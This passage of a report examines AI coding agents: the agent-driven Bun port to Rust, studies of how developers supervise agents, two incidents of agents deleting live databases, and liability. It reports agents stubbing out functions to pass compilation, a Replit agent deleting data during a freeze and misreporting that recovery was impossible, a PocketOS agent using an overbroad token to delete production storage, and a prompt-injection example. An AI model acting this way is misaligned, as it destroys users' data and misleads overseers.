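The aim was a mechanical translation. The new code would keep the old code's structure and behaviour, including its faults, and the team would improve it later. This made it possible to compare each new file with an original, and Bun's developers would still recognise their own code.

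The work went through several stages:

1. **Preparation.** Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a guide. Agents then worked out how long each piece of data has to stay in memory, which Rust requires programmers to make explicit.
2. **A trial.** Agents translated three of the 1,448 files, so that mistakes in the method would be cheap.
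3. **Translation.** Up to 64 agents translated the rest in about two days. For each file, one agent wrote the code, two reviewed it and another applied the corrections. None of the code worked yet.
4. **Compiling.** The Rust compiler found about 16,000 errors, and the agents divided them up and fixed them.
5. **Testing.** Agents worked through the failing tests, first on one machine and then in continuous integration. Two days after the first full run, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23.

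Sumner tried to fix the process rather than the code. Early on, agents sharing a folder ran commands that hid or discarded one another's work, so Sumner banned those commands. Later, when told to make the code compile, some agents replaced difficult functions with empty ones. They often justified a workaround with a long comment, so Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to explain it. Both habits stopped within a few hours.

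The reviewing agents saw only the change, not the author's reasoning, and were told to assume that the code was wrong. In one case, the new code called a library to close a connection, which the library would do a moment later. Rust's automatic clean-up freed the memory immediately, so the library would have used memory that had already been freed. The code compiled and looked plausible, but a reviewer caught the fault. The author and the reviewer were the same model, so separate context windows seem to be enough to catch at least some mistakes.

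### What the tests showed when Sumner merged the port

Bun's test suite is written in TypeScript and tests the finished program from the outside, so the same tests could run on both versions. By 14 May the Rust version passed the whole suite on all six combinations of operating system and processor. On Linux, the suite had 60,624 tests with nearly 1.4 million checks. Sumner checked by hand that the tests were really running, and reports that nobody skipped or deleted any.

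The model's work up to that point would have cost about $165,000 at list prices, not counting Sumner's time or any of the team's work after the merge. That is about 16 cents for each of the million lines added, close to the 20 cents a line for the C compiler.

By 8 July, the team had found and fixed 19 regressions, meaning things that worked in the Zig version but broke in the Rust one. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently.

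One involved assertions, which check that something is true while a program runs. Suppose the online shop's code has a line that saves an order and checks that the save succeeded. In Zig, the program does both. The agents chose a Rust assertion that runs only in the developers' debugging version. That version works, but the version for users leaves out the whole line, so it never saves the order. In Bun, a mistake of this type broke the automatic updating of some web pages during development.

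In another case, an agent left in a placeholder value of 64 where the original could use up to 2,048. This cut the number of long file names that Bun could track from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and some real projects went over the limit.

### Kelley's objection

Andrew Kelley created Zig, whose project bans AI-written contributions, and was glad to see Bun leave. But in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Kelley (2026) questions why anyone should trust the test suite, since the Zig version of Bun also passed it and still had all the bugs that Sumner complained about. Kelley argues that if the suite couldn't catch those bugs, passing it can't justify merging a million lines of unreviewed code.

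Users had run the Zig version for years and had reported many of the faults that the tests missed. The Rust version had no such history on the day of the merge. The 19 regressions found by July show that new faults got past the test suite, and there may have been more.

But Sumner also relied on Rust's compiler, which is particularly good at finding the memory faults that the old tests had missed. A line-by-line translation is also less likely than a fresh design to go wrong in untested places. "Unreviewed" is too strong, because agents reviewed every file and Sumner read a lot of the code beside the original, although no person read all of it. AkitaOnRails' *The Bun in Rust Response Andrew Kelly Should Have Written* (2026) defends the port on similar grounds, citing the trial run and the adversarial reviews.

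However, about 4% of the Rust code is in blocks marked "unsafe", where the programmer rather than the compiler is responsible for some of the memory checks. Sumner says most of these blocks are a single line, often a call to a library in another language, and expects the share to fall.

Kelley also objects to giving Rust the credit for Bun's improvements. Bun became 2% to 5% faster, which Sumner attributes to optimising the whole program at once, but Kelley points out that Zig supports this too. Sumner's own account shows that some of the reduction in Bun's size came from work unrelated to the change of language. A comparison of Bun before and after the port therefore can't isolate the effect of Rust. This objection concerns whether the port was worth doing and doesn't cast doubt on the agents' ability to do it.

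### How Bun has held up since

The Rust version reached users in stages:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 14 May | Sumner merges the port |
| 17 June | Claude Code starts using it |
| 20 August | Bun 1.4, the first stable release in Rust |
| 10 October | Version 1.4.3 fixes 166 issues |

Sumner writes that Claude Code started 10% faster on Linux after the switch, but that otherwise barely anyone noticed. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI tools, searched his copy of Claude Code in July and found the names of 563 Rust files and a version number that Bun hadn't released yet. This confirms that Anthropic was shipping the new version, but doesn't show how reliable it was.

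The best outside evidence comes from Prisma, a database company that runs its customers' applications on Bun. Prisma had two serious problems with the Zig version. The first was a memory leak when a program repeatedly read a stored file. In Prisma's test, the Zig version passed 900 megabytes after about 96 reads and eventually ran out of memory, while the Rust version peaked at about 118 megabytes over 4,096 reads. The second occurred when applications resumed after Prisma had paused them because nobody was using them. The Zig version waited forever on dead database connections, while the Rust version recovered.

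Prisma launched a public beta on the Rust version before its stable release, so it has some interest in defending the choice, but it doesn't sell coding agents. Its conclusion covers only its own workload. Prisma also says the unsafe code still needs auditing and that people still need to review the translated code in pieces small enough to reason about.

Bun 1.4 came out 14 weeks after the merge. In that time Sumner's team ran 11 rounds of AI security review and began continuous fuzzing of the code that reads input files, which had led to about 15 pull requests by July. It is safer to treat the 14 weeks as the time from a passing test suite to a release the team was willing to call stable than as the time verification took, because the team was also adding features. *Bun 1.4* (Jarred, Ciro and colleagues, 2026) lists many new commands and more than 2,900 fixed issues since version 1.3. Even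 so, 14 weeks is far less than the year the port would have taken by hand, if Sumner's estimate is about right.

Some users lost patience. Piirainen's *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, written just before the release, lists a series of missed dates from early July onwards. Piirainen also found more than 5,000 open pull requests and, in one month, about 15,800 commits from Bun's own bot, compared with 790 from Sumner. It is unclear how closely people can follow a project that changes this fast, though these figures don't show that the code is bad.

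Upgrading has also caused some trouble. エンジニアノート's *【JS・フロントエンド】Bun 1.3→1.4 移行ログ* (2026), a post on a Japanese programming blog, describes moving two small tools to version 1.4.4 in November, which broke four things. All four match deliberate changes listed in Bun's release notes, such as stricter rules for configuration files, so they weren't mistakes in the translation.

Work on the product has continued, and the additions in *Bun v1.4.3* include a built-in type checker (Sumner, 2026). But nobody seems to have published a count of regressions since July. The evidence so far suggests that the Rust version is usable in production and fixes some real faults. It doesn't show whether the Rust version has fewer faults overall than the old one.

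### What made each project possible

| | C compiler | OpenAI's internal product | Bun port |
|---|---|---|---|
| What showed that the work was right | Compiler test suites, real programs to build, and GCC | Acceptance criteria, automatic rules and users' feedback | Bun's test suite and the original Zig code |
| What people prepared | Tests, task locks and the mixed GCC build | Layers, linters, documents and regular clean-up | A translation guide and loops of writing and review |
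| People directing the agents | One researcher | Three engineers, later seven | One engineer |
| Cost of the model | Just under $20,000 | Not published | About $165,000 |
| Evidence from outside the company | Public source code | None | Public source code and production use |

The compiler and the Bun port each had an unusually good standard of correctness, which other people had written long before the agents started and a computer could apply thousands of times without human input. In *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, Gergely says that repeating the Bun port would require an extremely robust test suite, a motivated engineer who knows the code very well, and a willingness to spend a lot on the model.

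Some people find this achievement less impressive because the agents only had to match something that existed. The programmer Paul Dix, whom Willison quotes, replies that this undersells it, because agents can produce complex software wherever people can build a system to verify it. Dix seems right about the agents' ability, but his condition is demanding. Bun's tests grew over years along with the product, and a team without such a suite would have to decide what the software should do and then write one.

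A good standard doesn't guarantee a good product either. The agents that built the C compiler could compare it with GCC at any time, but the code it produced was still less efficient than GCC's least optimised code. A standard also doesn't replace the engineers. Carlini, Lopopolo and Sumner all describe spending their time on the tests, rules and instructions rather than on the code, and all three found problems that the agents hadn't solved by themselves, such as overwriting one another's work or accumulating poor code.

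OpenAI's products come closest to what most companies want, which is new software with no earlier version to copy. But they also come with the least evidence, because there is no public code to inspect and no count of defects. User feedback can partly replace a reference program, but only for faults that users notice and report.

None of the projects is old enough to show the effects of years of maintenance. OpenAI's internal product was five months old when Lopopolo described it, and the Rust version of Bun has been in the main code for less than seven months. Carlini's compiler has never had paying customers. Companies are also more likely to write about a project that worked than one they abandoned, so we can't tell from three successes how often such attempts fail.

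## How do people supervise coding agents, and what do they miss?

The engineers behind the C compiler, OpenAI's internal product and the Bun port supervised their agents mainly by improving tests, rules and instructions. Most developers work on a smaller scale, and research into how they supervise agents is new. It suggests that they put most of their effort into supervision before the agent starts and after it finishes, and see little of what it does in between. They tend to miss dangerous commands among many harmless ones, and faults in code they don't know well.

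### What experienced developers do

The most detailed account comes from Microsoft. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025. All of them used agents at work at least once a week, 12 used them daily, and 13 had been programming for seven years or more. The researchers asked what they did before, during and after an agent's run, and found four forms of oversight:

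| Form of oversight | What developers do | What makes it difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Setting limits beforehand | Write instruction files, list things the agent must never delete, choose how much it may do alone | They know little about how the agent works, and some have no say in how it is set up |
| Planning together | Draft and correct a plan, split the job into small pieces, write a key snippet of code themselves | They can't tell in advance how much detail the agent needs |
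| Watching | Look at the log of actions, pause or stop the agent | The agent's explanations can be wrong, and a run that has gone off course is hard to correct |
| Reviewing afterwards | Read the diff, run tests, ask another model to judge the work | There is a lot of code, somebody else wrote it, and every correction calls for another review |

Some of the developers spent a long time configuring limits for their agents, while others never changed the default settings. Developers planned partly to save effort later, since a small, well-defined task leaves less to review. One learned not to leave the planning to the agent after it made an important technical decision in one part of a project and, hours later, made another that conflicted with it.

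Hardly any of the developers watched an agent closely while it worked. Dhanorkar and colleagues think this is because they gave it small tasks that it finished quickly. Developers who noticed a problem partway through sometimes found it easier to stop the agent, rewrite the prompt and start again than to redirect it.

The developers talked most about reviewing the agent's work afterwards, and how carefully they reviewed it depended on the software. One approved every line of code that would become part of a larger system, because colleagues would make decisions based on that developer's knowledge of it. Others were happy to leave the decisions to the agent when building prototypes.

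The study shows that these practices exist, but not how common they are. Twelve of the 17 developers, like the researchers, worked at Microsoft, although the 12 were on separate teams and the other five described similar experiences. Most participants worked at well-resourced technology companies. Because participants gave agents fairly small tasks, the interviews reveal little about how people supervise long runs.

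### Four shortcuts

Developers didn't have time to review everything thoroughly, so they relied on shortcuts:

- **Treating the plan as a record of the work.** If the plan looked right, they assumed that the agent had followed it.
- **Treating passing tests as a guarantee.** One developer thought that if people took full responsibility for the tests, they could treat the source code as a "complete black box".
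- **Skimming.** They glanced at the names and inputs of functions, read the agent's summary, or had it draw a diagram of a large change.
- **Trusting the agent on unfamiliar ground.** One developer released a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, after reviewing lines that "looked legit".

Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness. That seems fair, but some are safer than others. Skimming at least lets developers apply their own knowledge of the code. The agent that wrote the code may also have written the plan and the tests, so all three can contain the same misreading of "customer".

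Trusting the agent in areas developers don't know well seems the riskiest, because they then check its work least where they are least able to spot a fault. One participant gave the same prompt to two agents and was more confident when they agreed. This is better than asking one agent, but Zhu and colleagues' experiments showed that different agents can all prefer the same option.

### How often people approve, interrupt and let agents run

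Companies that provide agents can observe how people use them as well as ask users about it. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) analysed use of Claude Code from late 2025 to early 2026. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people with 750 sessions.

Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted.) Anthropic's explanation is that beginners approve each action in advance, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when necessary.

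This is plausible, but people interrupted most often to correct Claude or give it missing technical information (32% of cases), rather than to prevent harm. Another 17% of interruptions happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. People also have to be paying attention to interrupt, which is easy during a typical turn of about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes in about three months.

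Claude also stopped to ask questions, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks, it did this more often than people interrupted it. These pauses can bring a person back at a useful moment, but Anthropic warns that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or fail to stop when it should.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks. When Claude Code did ask for permission, users agreed 97% of the time, but they rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented.

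Most of the commands were probably safe, so a 97% approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. The plans are an imperfect comparison, since someone can reject a harmless plan because they prefer another design. A test of whether people are paying attention would have to include a command they should refuse.

### Approving out of habit

Anthropic had a research company run an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks in a test environment. The testers knew that the research company was evaluating them but not what it was measuring. Partway through, the company replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

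Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. People blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

Anthropic's automatic classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89.0%, and missed 116. The testers caught only six of those it missed, so requiring approval from both the classifier and the tester would have raised the share blocked to 89.6%.

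Anthropic published the experiment to explain why the classifier would become the default in Claude Code, so it had an interest in the result. The testers also had nothing at stake, and a developer at the online shop would probably check a command that could delete the shop's orders more carefully. But low stakes don't easily explain why people did worse after more requests, since the stakes were low from the start.

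Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users could choose their own mode and a model judged the harm.

Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, agrees that constant requests for approval don't produce safe behaviour, but notes that the classifier still let 11% of the dangerous commands through. He wants more independent evidence, particularly about malicious instructions hidden in material an agent reads. He gives the example of a software package whose instructions tell the agent to download a second, malicious package before running the tests. The download would look like a normal part of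 the job.

Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The experiment suggests they will do this better if they don't have to approve dozens of harmless commands first.

### Less time for each change

Reviewers also have a limited number of hours:

time per change = reviewing hours ÷ number of changes

Suppose the online shop's developers spend 10 hours a week reviewing 20 changes, or 30 minutes on each. If agents double the number of changes to 40 and the developers still spend 10 hours reviewing, each change gets 15 minutes. If the changes also become 50% longer, the review time per line falls to a third of what it was.

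Corrections also use up some of that time. In Dhanorkar and colleagues' interviews, developers felt they had to reread everything after the agent fixed a problem, because the agent might have changed something else. A change that needs three rounds of review would get an average of five minutes per round.

At a company that He and colleagues studied, the number of pull requests grew much faster than the number of human reviewers. Automated review can handle part of the excess, but it doesn't help anyone at the company understand the code better.

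Surveys of companies report similar problems, though some come from businesses that sell a solution. InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026) covers a survey that Coleman Parkes ran for Undo, which sells tools for finding the causes of software failures. The survey found that agents had sped up the writing of code and moved the main bottleneck to debugging, understanding and maintaining it.

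*AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes a report suggesting that four in five organisations have had outages because of AI code. A large organisation could be counted after a single outage in thousands of changes, so the figure doesn't show that AI code fails more often than human code.

### Losing track of one's own code

Developers who write code by hand learn how it works as they write it. Alenezi (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration and the Transformation of Software Engineering Work*, draws on the computer scientist Peter Naur's idea that programming is building a theory. On this view, the lasting product of a software project is its developers' shared understanding of the problem and the program. That understanding fades when the developers leave, even though the code remains. Using agents adds the risk that nobody develops that understanding at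 all.

One of the Microsoft interviewees spent quite a while working out how to make a very small change to agent-written code, something like a font size. Developers interviewed for *Beyond the Commit* (2026) valued having written code themselves, partly because those who know the code deeply feel they can fix problems in live software faster. These are impressions, and neither study timed repairs.

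In a controlled study of students, *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), participants who used ChatGPT considered 44.6% of the code they submitted their own, compared with 80.8% for those who worked without AI. Eleven of the 29 ChatGPT users would have named it as a co-author or the main author. The ChatGPT users also performed better but retained less.

The lower retention suggests that in this case understanding of the code declined along with the feeling of ownership. The two don't always go together, since a developer can understand a colleague's code very well and can forget their own within a year.

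### Does using AI stop people from learning?

Developers need skill as well as familiarity with a particular program. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, January 2026) reports a randomised trial of whether AI interferes with learning on the job. The 52 developers, most of them junior, regularly used Python but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio. Half could use a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write the full solution when asked.

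Afterwards, everyone took a quiz without AI. It tested whether they could find errors, read code and explain the library's main concepts, because people need these skills to check AI-written code. It didn't test writing code, since developers can easily look up forgotten syntax.

The group with AI averaged 50%, compared with 67% for the group without it, and the gap was largest on the debugging questions. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI learned more because they ran into more errors and had to fix them on their own.

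The AI users' scores varied a lot with how they worked:

| How people used the assistant | Number of people | Average quiz score | Average time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Started with a question or two, then had it write everything | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Had it find and fix errors | 4 | 24% | 31 |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 |
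| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 |

People who asked only about concepts did about as well on the quiz as the group without AI, and finished faster than most other AI users. But these groups are tiny, and participants chose their own approach, so those who asked good questions may have been better at learning to begin with. The table suggests ways to use AI without losing the chance to learn, but doesn't show that they work.

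The main result is stronger because Shen and Tamkin assigned people to the two groups at random. Tamkin also works at Anthropic, which sells a coding agent and had little commercial reason to want this result. But people took the quiz straight after the task, so it doesn't measure what they would know months later. Anthropic notes that people in the trial were learning something new, and that AI may speed up work that uses skills people already have.

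The trial used a chat assistant, not an agent. Someone using an agent might learn even less, because they don't have to copy the code or pass on error messages. The trial also tested whether people gained a new skill, not whether experienced developers lost an old one. It is still unknown whether AI is eroding skills across the profession, and *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains why. Controlled experiments can measure learning but cover few people, while usage data cover many people but don't record what they learn.

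### Replit's deleted database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for people in the software business, was building an app with an agent made by Replit. After nine days, the agent deleted the app's live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,190 companies. Fortune (2025) reports that this happened during a freeze, when nothing was supposed to change.

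The agent had access to the live data because Replit used the same database for development and for the finished app. SaaStr says its team never imagined the two would share a database.

Lemkin tried to prevent the deletion. According to SaaStr, the agent received eleven warnings in capital letters not to make changes. But these were only text in a prompt, and Replit offered no way to enforce a freeze. Replit could have prevented the deletion by blocking the agent's access to the live database.

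The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data, but he tried anyway and got it back. When Lemkin questioned the agent, it generated an answer saying it had "panicked". Many reports repeated this, but it isn't reliable evidence of what caused the deletion.

Within days, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced separate databases for development and live use, better tools for restoring data, and a mode in which the agent could plan but not change anything. heise online reported that the database separation was still in testing and would reach all users over the following weeks. According to Replit's current documentation, development changes don't directly modify a published app's live data. SaaStr welcomed the changes but doubted that a planning mode would enforce a freeze.

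### PocketOS and the nine-second deletion

A similar incident in late April 2026 affected PocketOS, a start-up that makes software for car rental companies. Its founder, Jer Crane, was using the coding tool Cursor with Claude Opus 4.6. According to the AI Incident Database's *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026), the agent was doing a routine task in staging, a copy of the system for testing changes, when it hit a problem with login credentials. Without asking for help, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume that turned out to hold the live database.

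In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab of Railway, the company's hosting provider, explains that the agent found an access token, a kind of password for programs, on the user's computer. The token gave the agent full access to the company's Railway account, although Railway also offered tokens limited to a single project.

Once the agent had sent the command, probably nobody could have stopped the deletion, which took nine seconds according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*. Before that, PocketOS could have used a more limited token or kept the token where the agent couldn't find it, though Abdelwahab admits that Railway didn't make the choice of token obvious. Railway could also have delayed the deletion, as it did on its website, where users had 48 hours to undo deleting a volume. It applied no such delay when a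 program sent the same request directly.

Railway extended the 48-hour delay to requests from programs and began delaying the deletion of backups too. It also said it would make the different levels of access clearer.

Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reported a 30-hour outage and Crane's initial account that the backups were gone too. Railway later recovered all the data. Abdelwahab says the backups had only looked unavailable, and that the company keeps more copies elsewhere in case of disaster.

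In both cases, the most useful changes limited what an agent could reach or made its mistakes reversible. Watching the agent more closely would have helped little at PocketOS, and Lemkin had already been working closely with his for days. Agents can also damage things other than databases. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* reports a case involving junctions, which are folders that lead to other folders.

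### Saving attention for risky changes

If people can't review everything properly, they could concentrate on the changes that might do serious damage. Adobe's *3 Risk Checks for Developers Before Vibe Code Becomes a Production Problem* (2026) recommends this, distinguishing a prototype in an isolated environment from one connected to company systems. A bug that might be a useful lesson in isolation could leak data once the prototype is connected.

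Anthropic's usage data suggest that the number of truly risky actions could be manageable. Only 0.8% of the actions that agents took through its public interface for programmers appeared irreversible. If the shop's agents take 500 actions a day, that would be about four. A developer is much more likely to think carefully about four requests than about 500. (A model made these classifications, and they cover many kinds of work besides coding, so the shop's own figure could be quite different.)

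The same approach can free up time for code review. The shop has 10 hours for 40 changes, or 15 minutes each. If its developers read only the 10 riskiest changes, they can spend an hour on each. Suppose a 15-minute review finds 50% of serious faults and a one-hour review finds 80%. If a share s of the serious faults is in the 10 changes they read, they will find

0.8 × s

of all the serious faults. This is better than 50% only if s is above 62.5%. With 90% of the faults in those 10 changes, the developers would find 72%. With only half, they would find 40%, and it would have been better to review everything quickly.

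Selective review depends on sorting changes accurately by risk, which is hard. The PocketOS agent was working on a routine task in staging, so a system that sorted work by its description would have rated it low risk. Knowing the name of the action wouldn't have been enough either, because a volume deletion could be undone if made on Railway's website but not if requested by a program.

It seems safer to judge risk by what the agent can reach and whether someone can undo the result. Limiting an agent's access also makes it easier to sort tasks by risk, because an agent that can't touch live data can't delete it, even if someone misjudges the task. Willison also prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm if triggered in the wrong way.

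But limiting an agent's access doesn't prevent faults in the code that people release. An agent with no access to the shop's live orders could still write a rate limiter that allows 100 requests per user instead of per account. Somebody has to notice that mistake before or after the release, which raises the harder question of whether they need to read the code.

### Do people still need to read the code?

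The Microsoft interviewees disagreed about whether people need to understand every line of AI-generated code. One developer, who read every line, thought it "extremely problematic" not to know exactly what each line did in serious software. Another interviewee proposed treating the code as a black box. People would check that the tests captured what the product manager or designer wanted. If the requirements changed, people would update the tests and AI would regenerate the code.

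Alenezi is closer to the second view. He argues that as code becomes abundant, engineers' value lies increasingly in stating what they want, judging the results and overseeing the work. But he thinks they still need enough technical knowledge to step in when the tools fail.

There is a good case for reading less of the code that agents write. Human reviewers won't be able to read every line if agents keep producing more code, and they miss plenty of bugs that agents can find. OpenAI's team made human review optional for its internal product. Programmers already depend on libraries they have never read. But those libraries usually have many other users who report faults, and a shop's new checkout code doesn't.

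The main problem with checking results is that people check the results they can see. Adobe cites security researchers who found more than 5,000 AI-built web apps with no meaningful security. About 40% exposed sensitive information, including medical and financial records. Many of these apps presumably looked fine to their makers, because an app without access control still works for its owner. Security tests would have caught some of these problems if someone had thought to run them.

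Goals and tests can therefore replace most code reading where people can state the right result and a failure is easy to reverse. This is often true of a prototype or an internal sales dashboard. Code that handles payments, customers' data or permissions usually doesn't meet both conditions, so it makes sense for someone to read it closely. Most software falls between these cases, and a team can reconsider how closely to read a program's code as more people come to depend on it.

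Reading code doesn't guarantee understanding it, and the developer who reviewed every line of unfamiliar Go may not have understood it all. Asking questions about code may also help. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, the people who questioned the assistant about its code did best on the quiz, although there were only two of them. To check whether its developers still understand their software, a team could occasionally ask one of them to explain a recent change, or to find a planted fault, without an agent's help.

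## Who is liable when software written by agents fails?

A company that releases code nobody has read may still have to pay for the damage the code does. Liability is the part of accountability that a court or contract can enforce. An agent can't be liable, because in law it is neither a person nor a company and it owns nothing. Liability therefore falls on the people and organisations involved, and how much each pays depends on their contracts, the country and the kind of loss.

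### A payment charged twice

Suppose the online shop takes payments through an app made by a small software firm. A developer at the firm asks an agent to fix payments that fail when a bank is slow to reply. The agent makes the app send the charge again after five seconds without a reply. The tests pass because their simulated bank either replies at once or never replies. The firm's system merges and releases the change without anybody reading it. That weekend several real banks take six seconds to reply, and 2,000 customers pay $50 twice.

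The shop now holds $100,000 that it isn't owed. Some customers have also gone overdrawn and paid their banks $6,000 in fees, and the shop spends $14,000 fixing the problem.

The customers have the simplest claim. They agreed to pay once, so the shop has to return the second payment, whether a person or an agent wrote the code. It is less certain that the shop owes them the overdraft fees, but suppose it pays those too. It has now lost $20,000 of its own money and tries to recover it from the software firm. Contracts between businesses often cap such claims, for example at a year's fees. Under that cap, if the shop pays $500 a month for the app, it can recover at most $6,000.

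The firm then turns to the agent's provider. It would have to show that the provider broke a promise, and providers promise very little.

| Claim | Loss | Recovered | What limits the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers against the shop | $106,000 | $106,000 | Nothing, in this example |
| Shop against the software firm | $20,000 | $6,000 | A cap in their contract |
| Software firm against the agent's provider | $6,000 | Probably nothing | The provider's terms of service |

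The shop bears $14,000 of the loss, the firm $6,000 and the provider none, although the shop had no part in using the agent. The developer probably pays nothing, since employers usually answer for their employees' mistakes at work. A freelancer who sold the app directly would be in the firm's position.

### Terms of service from nine providers

Treude (2026), in *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering*, compared 14 policy documents from nine providers of AI coding tools. Two researchers independently sorted the clauses by what they covered, such as ownership or liability, and discussed the unclear ones until they agreed. In general, users receive the rights in the output and carry the responsibility for checking it and for what it does. The providers differ more in who pays if somebody sues:

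| Provider | Responsibility for the output | Indemnities and caps |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Users must check that output is accurate and suitable, with human review "as appropriate" | OpenAI protects business customers against some claims over output, but not if they ignored or switched off relevant safeguards |
| Anthropic (consumer terms) | Users act at their own risk | Anthropic pays at most the amount the user paid or $100, whichever is greater |
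| GitHub Copilot | Users must make sure that suggestions don't break the law or infringe anybody's rights | – |
| JetBrains | Users are solely responsible for what they submit | Users indemnify JetBrains for claims about their inputs and outputs |
| Cursor | Users answer for the content they submit | Users indemnify Cursor's maker for unauthorised use, legal violations and submitted content |
| Replit | Replit warns that code may be wrong and accepts no liability for its accuracy | Users indemnify Replit for losses caused by their use |

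An indemnity is a promise to cover somebody else's losses or legal costs. Under terms like Replit's, the software firm in the payment example could even have to indemnify the provider if a customer sued the provider.

OpenAI does offer customers some protection, but indemnities of this kind usually cover claims that the output copied somebody's protected work, so they would be little help with a bug that charged someone twice. A firm that released a payment change without reading it would also struggle to argue that it had reviewed the output as appropriate.

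The clauses Treude quotes are slightly less uniform than the overall conclusion suggests. OpenAI, Anthropic and Sourcegraph explicitly give users whatever rights exist in the output, while the clauses quoted from JetBrains and Google cover material that users put in. The only Amazon document cited is a 2023 service agreement for CodeWhisperer, an early coding assistant. The Anthropic figures come from its consumer terms, so a company with a commercial contract can't assume that the same cap applies.

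The comparison covers the terms as of 12 February 2026. Providers revise them often (OpenAI's and Cursor's were only weeks old on that date), so the version that matters in a dispute is the one the customer accepted. Few developers are likely to know what that version contains, because, as Treude notes, the duties are buried in long legal texts and rarely appear in the tools themselves.

### Is delegating a task the same as using a tool?

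Treude mainly objects that these contracts treat delegating work to an agent as merely using a tool. A user is as responsible for what an agent does unattended overnight as for a single accepted line of autocomplete. That was reasonable when a person saw each suggestion, but it assumes that users can check the output, which gets harder as agents do more.

Anthropic's terms are a partial exception. They were clearly written with agents in mind, since they cover text and also "Actions", including the manipulation of software. But the user bears the risk of those actions too.

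The reply is that whoever chooses to deploy an agent should answer for it. The software firm picked the task, gave the agent its permissions, decided nobody had to read the change and kept the profit from working faster. The provider knew nothing about the slow banks. The law has long held employers liable for employees they can't constantly watch, and it would be odd if a company could reduce its liability by replacing a careful employee with an unsupervised program. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal took a similar view. It ordered the airline to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about fares, and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

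This reply is convincing about the customers, who had no say in how the firm worked and shouldn't have to investigate which model wrote a line of code before they get their money back. It is less convincing about how the firm and the provider should divide the cost afterwards, because some faults are much easier for the provider to prevent. Suppose a model often adds unsafe retries, which cost 1,000 firms an average of $500 each a year. Retraining the model costs $100,000 and would save the firms $500,000 a year in total. If the contracts leave every loss with the firms, the provider's only reason to pay for the retraining is to keep its customers, and each firm's loss is too small to be worth fighting over.

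Treude suggests assigning responsibility separately for each event: starting an action, approving a plan, carrying out a change, and merging or releasing it. In the payment example, the firm's developer started the action, nobody approved a plan, the agent carried out the change, and the firm's own rule triggered the release. The provider was involved only in carrying out the change. This supports making the firm pay most of the cost, but not necessarily all of it if the provider was well aware of the model's habit.

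The rest of Treude's research agenda is mostly about making such a division workable. Agents would read a project's policies from its instruction files and follow them. Tools would record the prompts, tool calls and model version behind each change. Researchers would work out who is responsible for problems that enter through an input, such as a file containing somebody else's private code. They would also study how developers understand the terms. A prominent disclaimer might make people more careful, or a promise that they "own" the output might make them too confident. Treude doesn't propose a new legal rule, and the paper has no data on how often firms bear such losses.

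### Product liability in the European Union

Contracts have less effect where product liability law applies. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces rules from 1985 and explicitly makes software a product. It covers products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. The first published version said "after 9 December", which the Council of the EU's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* changed. Member states must put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. According to Nicolas's *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026), the new rules cover apps, software and AI systems in Germany from that day.

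Liability under the directive doesn't depend on fault. An injured person has to prove only that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A company that carefully reviewed every line of an agent's change is still liable if the result is defective.

However, the directive would do little for the customers who paid twice. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), property damage and loss of data. The explanatory recitals in the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) exclude claims based only on financial loss. The customers would have to rely on their contract with the shop or on other national law. If the shop is a company, it couldn't claim either, because the directive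 gives only natural persons a right to compensation.

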